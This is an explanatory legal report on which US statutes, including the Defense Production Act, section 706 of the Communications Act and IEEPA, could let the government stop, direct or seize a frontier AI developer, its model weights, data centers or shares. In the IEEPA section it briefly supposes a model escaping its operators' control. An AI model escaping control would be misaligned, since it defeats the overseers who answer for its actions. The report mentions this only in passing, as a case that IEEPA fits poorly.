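# Legal powers beyond the Defense Production Act for seizing or directing a US AI developer

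## Where the government's power over an AI developer has to come from

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American examples. No federal statute sets out how the government might take one over. The government would have to use older powers over factories in wartime, communications networks, foreign-owned assets, exports, patent applications, nuclear secrets, and any private property it is willing to pay for. The most familiar source of such powers is the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first and allocate industrial output. Congress wrote most of these laws with mills, mines or telegraph lines in mind, so an official who wants to stop, direct or take over an AI company has to work out which law fits, and the fit is often poor.

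People usually call the extreme case "nationalization". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word can hide as much as it explains, and asks instead who has custody of a system, who may release it, who may use it and who makes the final decision. Those are better questions, but a lawyer still has to restate them in terms of objects and people, because that is what statutes apply to.

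### Five targets and three kinds of order

Customers use most frontier models over the internet, while the models stay on the developers' servers. An official might want to shut that service off, block foreign users, or give the military access without the developer's usual conditions. Any of these actions would leave the company intact, and its own engineers would have to carry them out.

A model's weights are the file of numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The government could copy the weights and leave the developer's copy in place, which it could not do with a steel mill. For the same reason, an order to lock the weights away would not affect copies that already exist elsewhere through a business partner, a theft or an open release. The file alone would not be enough to serve the model to many users. The government would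 also need a great many chips, the developer's software for running the model, and people who understand both.

Those chips sit in data centers, and developers rent much of that space from cloud companies. The government could therefore direct an order to a cloud company without naming the developer. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI because a handful of them host the training, the deployment and much of the security monitoring.

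A developer also has staff, who know how to build the next model, and shares, which carry votes for the board. Of the things the government could take, only a majority of the shares would bring lasting control without a new order for every decision. Even a majority might not be enough, because some developers have given a nonprofit or a trust the power to choose directors.

The government can give a company three kinds of order: stop an activity, do certain work, or hand something over. In court, a company told to stop will argue that the government is regulating it without authority, or that the order is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. A company told to work will dispute the terms of the job, and one told to hand something over will ask to be paid its value. Real orders mix these types. President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills was formally an order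 to hand over property, but its purpose was to keep people working.

### The steel seizure case

That seizure produced the leading case on what a president may do to a private company in an emergency, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers failed to agree on a new contract. Mediation and a referral to the federal Wage Stabilization Board both failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed an executive order directing his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and run them. The owners kept title, and Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents as operating managers for the United States. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again on April 21,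 but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge enjoined the seizure on April 30, and an appeals court stayed the injunction the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3. It left the government in control of the mills while the case was pending but barred Sawyer from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. On June 2 it ruled for the companies, 6 to 3. The union walked out, and the strike lasted 53 days.

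Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court began with the rule that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and the government did not rely on one. Congress had passed seizure statutes, but Truman chose not to use them. When Congress wrote the main federal law on strikes in 1947, it considered adding a seizure power and decided against it. As for the Constitution, Black held that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production.

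The government had a serious argument, which Chief Justice Fred Vinson laid out in his dissent. He argued that Congress had ordered a huge rearmament program that could not survive a steel stoppage, that the Constitution charges the president with executing the laws, and that earlier presidents had acted first in a crisis and reported to Congress afterwards, as Truman did. Justice Tom Clark, one of the six justices in the majority, also accepted that a president has some power to act in a grave emergency. He voted against Truman because Congress had already laid down procedures for this kind of crisis and Truman had not followed them.

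Courts have made most use since of the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress has said about them:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. Power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything the president holds alone plus everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only the office's own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the answer tends to depend on events.
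3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. Power is then "at its lowest ebb": the office's own powers, minus whatever Congress may lawfully take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed several laws on the subject and Truman's order matched none of them. The Supreme Court called Jackson's scheme the accepted framework for evaluating executive action in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

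A president who seized an AI developer without statutory authority would argue that the danger is pressing and that Congress has been silent about frontier AI, which puts the seizure in the "twilight zone" where presidential power is uncertain. The company would reply that Congress has passed many statutes on seizing businesses, blocking transactions and controlling technology, each with conditions, and that a president who skips those conditions is defying Congress. Under the reasoning of *Youngstown*, the company has the stronger argument, at least where a statute addresses nearly the same situation. Even a seizure under a valid statute can still violate the First Amendment or leave the government owing compensation.

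### The Defense Production Act as a baseline

The search for legal power therefore starts with statutes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys them broadly. It was written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. Its short answer to whether existing law could support a full regime for tracking and licensing AI hardware and models is "no", but it ranks the available powers by likely usefulness. It rates the DPA, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the main basis of US economic sanctions) as promising, and the Atomic Energy Act and the emergency clause of the Communications Act as less so. This ranking is suited to a regulator, and someone who wanted to silence or seize a single company would order the powers differently. They would also add eminent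 domain and the wartime seizure statutes, which the memorandum does not list.

The DPA heads the ranking, and three of its powers matter here. Under the priority power, an agency puts a rating on a contract, and the supplier must accept the work and do it ahead of unrated orders. The allocation power lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to chosen uses, though the Institute for Law & AI notes that no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War. Section 705 lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and Biden's order relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. All three powers are in force as of early December 2026, but the Act is due to expire on December 11. It previously expired on September 30, 2025, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a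 budget watchdog, records a lapse from October into November. Congress has since passed short extensions, the latest of which was part of a stopgap spending law and moved the end date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. A House bill would renew the Act to 2031 and confine the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill cleared committee 41 to 0 but had no Senate companion as of August.

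Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend to AI models. Critics of Biden's order said that the Act concerns production and cannot support restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum calls that argument legally dubious, but grants that open-ended reporting was unusual compared with the one-off industry surveys of the past. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act on Anthropic. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. If the government wants the existing model on its own terms of use, it can point to the Act's definition of "materials", which includes products and related technical information, since a model already on sale looks like a product. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order from a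 buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise, and a usage policy is arguably such a term. If the government wants a model retrained to drop its refusals, the company can point to the same rules, which let a supplier decline an order for something it does not supply. The company would also invoke the First Amendment and the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before reading a statute to grant a power of vast importance. The government would answer that Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense", and that a vendor should not decide which lawful missions the military may pursue.

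### What the Act does not clearly give

It would be hard to order a shutdown under the DPA, because a priority rating puts one job ahead of another, which makes it an awkward way to stop a job altogether. In a memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI sketches two workarounds. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its licensing conditions, or it could order companies that fall short to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models. The Institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and thinks it unlikely. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the priority power to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, and the Biden administration never used the allocation power. When the government did force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, it used export control law.

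The Defense Production Act gives the government almost no power to impose secrecy. Section 705 has a confidentiality rule with criminal penalties, but the rule protects information that a company gives to the government. It does not stop a developer from publishing its own research or describing a new training method at a conference. To keep an idea from spreading, as opposed to a product, the government would need a different legal power.

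As passed in 1950, the Act included a Title II that let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Under *Youngstown*, a company resisting seizure today could argue that Congress gave the president this power and then let it lapse, so a president who takes it back is acting against Congress's will. The government could reply that an expired law forbids nothing. That is true, but the Court in 1952 gave weight to Congress's mere refusal to enact a seizure power. Title III, which survives, provides for loans, purchases and subsidies. The government might use it to buy a stake in a developer that wanted the money, but not to force a sale.

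The original Defense Production Act (DPA) also had titles on wages and on settling labor disputes, but both expired along with its requisition power. A permanent section now bars anyone from reading the Act to allow wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. Officials still see the Act's remaining power over production as leverage, even in a dispute about management. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays a November 2026 report that Pentagon leaders discussed using the DPA to get the chipmaker Nvidia to restore its ousted chief executive, Jensen Huang. The newspaper points out that the law does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company, but one administration official thought it could force Nvidia to shift production.

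The Defense Production Act lets the government recruit engineers and researchers but not compel them to work. Agencies can hire experts outside the normal civil service at higher pay. They can also set up a reserve of executives for emergencies, though it had no active units at the time of the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum. The Act's priority power explicitly excludes "contracts of employment," so a rated order binds the company that receives it, but the people who would do the work can still resign.

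## National emergency declarations and the power over communications networks

Some of the broadest powers Congress has written into federal law become available only when the president formally declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring one. Congress passed it after a Senate committee tried to find out how many emergency powers presidents already had. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, published in March 2026, reports that at the time of the committee's search, the only searchable database of federal law was at an Air Force facility in Colorado. *Senate Report 93-549*, the committee's report, put the total at 470 provisions. The committee warned that together these provisions would let a president rule without normal constitutional processes, for example by seizing property and controlling all communication.

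### How an emergency begins and ends

The president signs a declaration, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Congress did not define "emergency", so the president decides what counts as one. The president must name the laws the government intends to use, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. Until then the declaration has no legal effect (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

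An emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which presidents usually do. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran during the 1979 hostage crisis, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades. The one that President George W. Bush declared three days after the September 11 attacks is also still in force (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). Emergencies that had ended by September 2019 had lasted 9.6 years on average, according to *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), a survey by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. A few emergencies do lapse. One declared in 2020 over the security of the power grid seems to have ended because nobody renewed it, and President Trump declared a new one on the same subject in August 2026.

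Congress can end an emergency early, but doing so is much harder than it intended when it passed the Act. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* explains that the Act originally let any member of either house force a vote on a concurrent resolution, which takes effect without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress may not override the executive branch this way. Ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses.

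Congress tried and failed to end a national emergency in 2019. President Trump had declared one at the southern border to pay for a wall after Congress repeatedly refused him the money (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency stayed in place. A joint resolution did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but it had President Biden's signature.

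### What a declaration does by itself

Declaring a national emergency does not by itself take property or order a company to do anything. AI figured in the reasons for the August 2026 emergency over the power grid. The law firm King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System* (2026) reports the administration's view that investment in data centers and AI has made the grid more important and a successful attack on it more damaging. The order declaring the emergency, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act and a general law on delegating presidential functions. Trump's declaration alone did not require a developer whose data centers draw power from that grid to stop a model or hand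 over a file. An official would have to order that under one of those statutes, and the statute would have to allow it.

The government already has many emergency declarations it could use. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 up to June 24, 2026. The Preamble counted 48 emergencies in force that March, before Trump added the new one for the grid. Four of the emergencies in force are closely related to an AI developer's business: one from 2001 on export controls, one from 2015 on malicious cyber activity from abroad, one from 2019 on foreign technology in American communications networks, and one from 2023 on American investment in sensitive technologies overseas.

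A president can use an existing national emergency to support a new measure. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the 2015 cyber emergency to have the Commerce Department draw up rules requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, the Institute for Law & AI notes. In 2017 Trump used the post-9/11 emergency for a less closely related problem, a long-running shortage of Air Force pilots. An administration acting against a developer might therefore not need to declare a new emergency, although it would still have to name the statute it was using.

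As of September 2019, the Brennan Center counted 136 statutory emergency powers, of which 123 were available when the president declared an emergency and 13 required a declaration by Congress. More recent counts also exceed 130. Of the powers in the 2019 count, 96 required only the president's signature on the declaration, and 12 more had only a token condition, such as a certificate from an agency head whom the president can instruct. Most of the powers have little to do with AI, such as one that lets members of the Coast Guard act as notaries public.

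Only a handful of the powers available in a declared national emergency could matter to a frontier developer. Presidents use IEEPA, the sanctions law, far more than any other. A declaration also lets the government keep secrecy orders on patent applications in force for longer and call up military reservists, some of whom may work for AI companies. It lets the president waive limits on the Defense Production Act's investment power. It also makes available part of section 706 of the Communications Act, the main federal power to close or take over communications equipment.

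### Challenging the emergency in court

A developer that sued over the declaration itself would probably lose. Diamond (2026) writes in *One Emergency After Another* that courts often treat whether an emergency exists as a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Judges also have no statutory definition of "emergency" to apply. Diamond, a lawyer who wants courts to be much more suspicious of emergency claims, counts nearly 100 provisions that carry no real condition apart from the declaration. When a president uses one of those, a judge has very little to measure the action against.

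Companies do better arguing that the statute does not allow the government's action than disputing the emergency itself. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because IEEPA did not authorize them. It had earlier rejected Biden's cancellation of student debt, which relied on the COVID-19 emergency, because it also went beyond the statute he invoked. Neither case required the Court to decide whether the emergency was genuine.

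Diamond would have courts go further and take a "harder look" at the government's reasons, with evidence hearings and wider access to documents. There are some signs of judges doing this. A judge Trump had appointed blocked him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding his determination "simply untethered to facts". But the law on calling up the Guard sets factual conditions that a judge can check. Where Congress set no such condition, the government can fairly argue that Congress chose to trust the president's judgment and left itself a way to end the emergency.

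Under Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, an emergency declaration puts the president in the strongest position only for acts that the named statute covers, and it does not help with other acts. Section 706 is a good test of this limit because its wording is broad and its drafters did not have computers in mind.

### The terms of section 706

In 1912 Congress let the president close radio stations, or have the government use them if it paid just compensation, in time of war, public peril or disaster. The Communications Act of 1934 kept that power as section 606. Congress renumbered the section 706 in 1984, but it is still at 47 U.S.C. 606. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* contains the full text, and the wording of the radio power is the same in a 2026 release, *Title 47—Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*.

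During a war in which the United States is engaged, subsection (a) lets the president direct carriers to give essential messages priority. A carrier is roughly a company that transmits other people's messages for hire, which does not describe a developer selling access to a model. The president could use (a) to make a carrier transmit military traffic to a model first, but not to make the developer run military jobs first on its chips.

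Subsection (c) covers radio. An ordinary national emergency is enough to invoke it, provided the president considers action necessary for national security or defense. The president may then suspend or amend Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules for any equipment that can emit electromagnetic radiation. The president may also close any radio station and remove its equipment, or let a federal department use or control the station. The power to close and to take control also covers other devices that can emit between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles (10 kHz to 100 GHz) and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

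Subsection (d) gives matching powers over wire communication facilities, with no frequency range or navigation test. The trigger is much narrower. The president must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States", so a pandemic or a criminal hacking campaign would not be enough. The powers last until six months after the war or threat ends. Congress also reserved the right to end them earlier by concurrent resolution, but after *Chadha* that clause probably has no legal effect.

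Under subsection (e), the president determines just compensation for the use or control of a facility and asks Congress for the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The subsection does not provide payment for closing a facility, so a developer whose service the government had only shut off would have to seek compensation under the Constitution.

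A standing executive order delegates most of these powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy once the president makes the required proclamation and findings. Willful disobedience is a crime. The maximum fine for a company is $5,000, which would not deter a frontier developer, but an individual can be imprisoned for up to a year. The maximum prison term rises to 20 years for a person who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

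### The record from the Second World War

Subsection (c) was used during World War II, although the Institute for Law & AI says it "has never been utilized" and gives that as one reason to doubt that anyone will use it against AI. On December 8, 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the FCC ordered most amateur radio stations off the air. Two days later President Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8964 on the use and control of radio stations and on priority for messages, the subjects of subsections (c) and (a). President Truman revoked it in February 1947, in an order that cited section 606 among its authorities.

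The order of December 10 is stronger evidence than the amateur closures, because the FCC acted before Roosevelt signed his order and has its own licensing powers. The Institute's remark holds at most for computers, since no president is known to have used the section to close or take over a data center.

Congress extended the power to wire communications by adding subsection (d) on January 26, 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt issued an order on wire facilities that March. The navigation test dates from 1951, when Congress amended subsection (c) to cover any radio equipment that an enemy might use to navigate. A bomber crew can find a city by homing in on a strong transmitter there, which is also why the government drew up CONELRAD, a plan to move broadcasters off their normal frequencies during an attack.

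### A data center under the radio power

Some equipment at a data center, such as a satellite dish or a wireless network, may count as a radio station. The president could close such stations in an emergency, but the building would still have its fiber-optic cables, which carry nearly all of the traffic. Mobile phone towers are radio stations too. Closing them would cut people off from a model and every other service they use on their phones, but would hardly affect customers in wired offices.

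To reach the servers themselves, the government would have to treat them as "devices". They may well pass the frequency test, because their processors switch billions of times a second and leak faint radio noise in the gigahertz range, well within the limits of 10 kHz and 100 GHz. This noise is why the FCC has interference rules for computers.

Servers are less likely to meet the five-mile test, because nobody could steer by the radiation that leaks from a server rack five miles away. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the section might still cover computers that run AI systems "capable of aiding navigation". A government lawyer could develop this argument, since current models can plan a route or read a map, the statute only requires that a device be "suitable", and Congress did not limit the term to beacons.

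The developer would answer that the five-mile limit measures how far a signal carries and makes little sense for software that gives directions to users anywhere in the world. The government's reading would also make every smartphone and laptop in the country a navigational aid that the president could switch off. A court applying the major questions doctrine would want much clearer statutory language before accepting that, and the purpose of the 1951 amendment also favors the company. The Institute offers its own reading tentatively, saying it is unclear whether courts would apply the section to AI systems at all.

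The power to change FCC rules covers more equipment because it has no navigation test. In principle, the president could suspend the rules that allow computers to operate even though they emit radio noise. But subsection (g) forbids any change that the FCC could not lawfully make itself, and the FCC regulates computers because of the interference they cause. A rule that singled out one developer's servers because of what its model can do would look like a pretext.

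### A data center under the wire power

The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signs, signals, pictures or sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition includes equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". Optical fiber fits this definition fairly easily. When a customer uses an AI model over the internet, the question reaches the data center as a signal and the answer leaves the same way. The cables into the building are therefore facilities for wire communication, and so are the routers and switches that direct the traffic.

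The chips that compute the answer are a harder case. The government would argue that every answer goes out over a wire, which makes the servers part of the apparatus for sending it. It would add that Congress wrote "any facility or station" in the first weeks of a world war and meant the phrase to cover everything. The developer would reply that its servers compose the message and the network carries it, and that a newspaper did not become a telegraph station by having a telegraph line in its office. Congress drew a similar distinction in 1996, when it defined an "information service", which generates or transforms information, separately from the telecommunications that carry it. The government could respond that subsection (d) is not limited to telecommunications companies. The developer still seems to have the stronger argument, although neither side could cite a ruling on a data center.

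The government may not need to win the dispute to force a shutdown. It could order network operators to disconnect the cables, or close the routers and leave the servers alone.

### The "internet kill switch"

Many people have worried about subsection (d) for this reason, though their concern was the whole internet. In Senate testimony, Healy (2024) repeated a common description of it as a potential internet "kill switch". The label became popular in 2010, when Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a bill on cyber emergencies that critics said would let the president turn off the internet. Supporters replied that section 706 already gave the president sweeping power over communications networks and that the bill would make the use of that power less likely. Congress did not pass the bill. In 2020 members of both parties introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act to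 cut back section 706, but it also failed.

Engineers have long doubted that a single order could shut down the whole American internet, because it consists of thousands of networks and traffic can be rerouted around a gap. A frontier model is an easier target because it runs in a limited number of large data centers, and officials can find out who owns them and who provides their connections.

The legal objections also depend on the scope of the order. An order to shut down the internet would restrict speech across the country and immediately raise First Amendment objections. An order aimed at one company's data centers would affect much less speech, though the company and its customers could still challenge it as a prior restraint. The government's case would be strongest if it were responding to something the model was doing over the network, such as breaking into other computers, and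 weakest if it objected to what the model told people.

### Cutting off users and taking the weights

If the president proclaims a threat of war, he or she could probably use section 706 to cut a model off from most of its American users. Courts would be reluctant to question the proclamation, and shutting down cables and routers is close to what Congress intended in 1942. Without a threat of war, the government would have only the radio power in subsection (c), which doesn't cover fiber connections.

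The section deals with facilities within the jurisdiction of the United States, so even after a successful order, copies of the model on servers abroad could keep answering questions, including questions from Americans whose connections still worked. The developer's engineers could also keep training and testing models inside the building after the network links were closed.

The section is a much weaker basis for obtaining the weights. The government's best argument rests on its power to remove the "apparatus and equipment" of a wire facility it has closed. If a court agreed that the servers are part of such a facility, officials could remove the storage drives holding the weights. Alternatively, a federal department could take control of the servers and run the model in place, with the developer's engineers still working, and pay compensation for that period.

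The developer would argue that a power over equipment does not extend to the trade secrets stored on it, and that Congress said nothing about copying files. It could also cite subsection (g), which bars any action under the wire power whose effect would outlast that power. The government can return a data center to its owner six months after the threat of war has passed, but a copy of the weights would still be useful after that date, so a government that wanted to keep one would need another statute.

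## Freezing property and blocking deals under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977 to deal with foreign threats in peacetime, applies to property of every kind, including servers. To use its main power against an AI developer, an official would have to show that a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the developer's property. The best-known frontier developers are American corporations, so they would first dispute the claim of a foreign interest.

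### The threat and the nine verbs

Before using the Act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come from outside the United States "in whole or substantial part", a phrase the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania quoted from the statute in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). The president may then use the powers only against that threat. A new threat requires a new declaration, according to the copy of the law published by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most American sanctions.

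A purely domestic danger, such as an American model escaping its operators' control, would not fit this test well. But government lawyers could usually find a foreign element easily, such as spies trying to steal the weights or a hostile army using the model through remote access. Judges would be reluctant to second-guess the government on this.

The company could reply that Congress has already dealt with theft by foreigners and treated the American owner as the victim. Section 1708 of title 50, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lets the president freeze the property of foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant cyber-espionage against American technology. It does not mention freezing the property of the firm they stole from. But the section preserves any authority the president has under other laws, so it does not rule out a broader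 use of IEEPA.

Section 1702(a)(1)(B) sets out the central powers as a list of verbs. The U.S. Supreme Court counted nine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), its ruling on President Trump's tariffs.

| Verb | Possible use against a developer |
|---|---|
| Investigate | Demand records about foreign investors and customers |
| Block, while an investigation is pending | Freeze accounts and equipment before officials have reached a conclusion |
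| Regulate | Set rules for foreign access to a model |
| Direct, compel | Order the company to make a transfer |
| Nullify, void | Undo a share sale or a cloud contract |
| Prevent, prohibit | Forbid banks, suppliers and customers to deal with the company |

These verbs cover almost anything a person can do with property, including holding, using and exporting it. The president usually signs an executive order and leaves the details to a department, most often the Treasury. Anyone who willfully violates the order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, so banks and suppliers tend to comply at once. The president can also require anyone to keep full records and supply information under oath, according to the statute's text on OpenJurist.

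The easiest way to use the Act on a developer would be to cut off some of its foreign customers. In 2024 the Treasury barred Americans from supplying certain cloud-based business software to anyone in Russia. A similar order could bar a developer from selling remote access to its models in a named country while its American service continued.

Another established use of the Act is against foreign technology in American networks. Trump's Executive Order 13873 of May 2019 declared an emergency over foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in communications technology and services. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania observed that the order did not name a country or a product. The Commerce Department used the order in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian firm Kaspersky. An American developer might come under the order if it built its products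 on a Chinese company's model or bought network equipment from an adversary, but the order would be hard to apply to a model the developer had trained itself.

### Foreign interests in an American company

The Act can apply to a company even if it is chartered in the United States. On December 14, 2001, the Treasury froze all the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, and officials searched its headquarters. The charity argued that no foreign national could have an interest in the property because an American corporation owned all of it.

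In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Easterbrook agreed that the charity was an American citizen even though two of its three board members were foreigners, because foreign directors or stockholders don't change a corporation's nationality. He still ruled for the government because the Act's reach depends on who benefits from property and how it could be controlled and used, not on who holds bare legal title. He reasoned that the president could surely freeze money that al Qaeda put into a Delaware subsidiary. Global Relief spent its funds on people abroad, so foreigners had a beneficial interest in those funds.

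A commercial AI developer is a much less obvious case. Its clearest foreign links are its shareholders. SoftBank of Japan led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar bought shares in Anthropic that September. Investors worldwide own shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. The government would stress that the statute covers "any interest" and that shareholders benefit from the company's earnings. Treasury rules support this argument because they define an interest as one of any nature, direct or indirect.

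Easterbrook's reasoning gives the company a good argument. He looked at how the assets "could be controlled and used", and a foreign fund with a minority stake cannot decide what happens to the weights. A few months later, the Supreme Court held in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* that a parent company does not own its subsidiary's assets just because it owns the shares, although that case concerned a different statute. The Treasury treats a company as automatically blocked only when sanctioned owners together hold at least half of it. If a small stake held by a friendly country's fund were enough, the president could freeze most large American companies. Judge Richard Cudahy, who joined the ruling against Global Relief, warned that the idea of a foreign interest may sometimes be tenuous and needs care.

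The government would have a stronger legal case for freezing foreign investors' shares. The investors could not then sell the shares or collect dividends, and probably could not vote them. The developer would keep operating normally, although it might struggle to raise money.

The Act covers foreign customers' interests in their contracts, prepaid credits and uploaded files. However, a subscription lets a customer query the model but gives them no share in it. The Emirati company G42 agreed in 2025 to build a data center in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use. This similarly gives G42 an interest in the building, but not obviously in any weights OpenAI stores there. American officials could still give OpenAI orders about those servers, because the Act applies to dealings by anyone subject to American jurisdiction.

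### A blocking order from the first day

Suppose the president finds that a hostile state's agents have gained influence inside a frontier developer and are using its model to plan attacks. The president declares an emergency over that state's use of American AI and authorizes the Treasury to block the property of anyone who gives the state material support. OFAC then adds the developer to its sanctions list. The government could plausibly claim a foreign interest, though the company denies there is one.

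The notice that OFAC sent to the Holy Land Foundation, another American charity, covered all of the foundation's property, including its offices, furnishings, equipment, vehicles and bank accounts. If the developer received such a notice, its banks would freeze its money and it could not pay salaries or electricity bills. Cloud companies would have to stop renting it chips. American customers could no longer pay it or use its service, so the model would go offline even though nobody had ordered a shutdown.

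The weights would stay where they were, but the company could not sell them, license them or send them abroad. Its engineers could resign, but they would need permission to keep working for a blocked employer. An order that didn't exempt security staff could therefore leave nobody allowed to guard the weights the government was worried about, so officials would probably have an exemption ready on the first day.

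The company would not be entitled to a hearing before the freeze. Easterbrook accepted that the government may freeze assets first, since an enemy with advance notice could move them abroad. He also accepted that a judge may look at classified evidence without showing it to the company. The owner could claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims only if the freeze turned out to be invalid.

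The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, is a better basis for a challenge. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that the Treasury's blocking of the charity KindHearts' assets was a seizure. According to Charity & Security Network, the judge relied on an Oregon court's reasoning that if holding luggage for 90 minutes is a seizure, so is indefinitely freezing all of an organization's assets. The appeals court for the western states, where most frontier developers are based, held in 2011 that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant in the Oregon case. But a judge in Washington, D.C., had decided in 2002 that blocking was not a seizure. Even if a warrant is required, getting one might delay the government by only a day or two.

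### The price of a license

A blocked company can ask the Treasury for a license to carry on particular activities, and can ask it to reconsider the listing. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* describes both procedures. The Act mentions licenses but does not list the conditions officials may attach to them, so the government could use those conditions to direct how a blocked company operates.

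In the example, the Treasury might let the developer pay its staff and serve hospitals if it kept the weights at approved sites and admitted government inspectors. It might add a ban on new training runs or require certain investors to sell their shares. Sanctions have led to similar changes at foreign companies. In January 2019 the Treasury lifted sanctions on the Russian aluminum producer Rusal and two related companies after the oligarch Oleg Deripaska cut his ownership below half. The companies also accepted changes to their boards and agreed to report regularly to the Treasury.

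An American developer would have stronger legal grounds to challenge such conditions than Rusal did. Because the Act's powers may be used only against the declared threat, a condition about foreign access would be easier for the government to defend than a demand that the company retrain its model for the Pentagon. A condition about what the model may tell Americans would also raise First Amendment objections. But a company that cannot pay its staff may accept such terms long before a court considers them.

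### Keeping title and taking it

Blocking property does not change who owns it. Unlike Secretary Sawyer, who ran the steel mills for the United States in 1952, the Treasury does not run a company it has blocked. Blocking alone does not allow it to sell an AI developer's chips, appoint its directors or use its model weights for the military.

The government might try to get around this by relying on the verbs "direct" and "compel", which the statute applies to transfers. To end the Iran hostage crisis, the United States ordered American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets, and the Supreme Court upheld those orders in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). A lawyer could argue that the president may likewise compel a developer to transfer a copy of its weights to a federal agency. But the Iranian assets belonged to Iran, and the orders were part of an agreement to return them. Congress also wrote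 separate, much narrower rules for taking title, which would serve little purpose if "compel" already allowed it.

In 2001 Congress added a confiscation power to IEEPA as section 1702(a)(1)(C). When the United States is engaged in armed hostilities, or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it, the president may confiscate property belonging to a foreign person, organization or country that planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Title passes to an agency or person the president chooses, who may use or sell the property for the benefit of the United States. Lexaris' *50 USC 1702* lists the best-known example, Executive Order 13290, which President George W. Bush used to take title to Iraqi government property in March 2003.

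This power would let the president take an enemy government's shares in an AI company, but it does not cover the property of the company's American owners. An enemy's misuse of an American developer's model would not make the developer foreign, so the clause does not let the president confiscate the model's weights for that reason.

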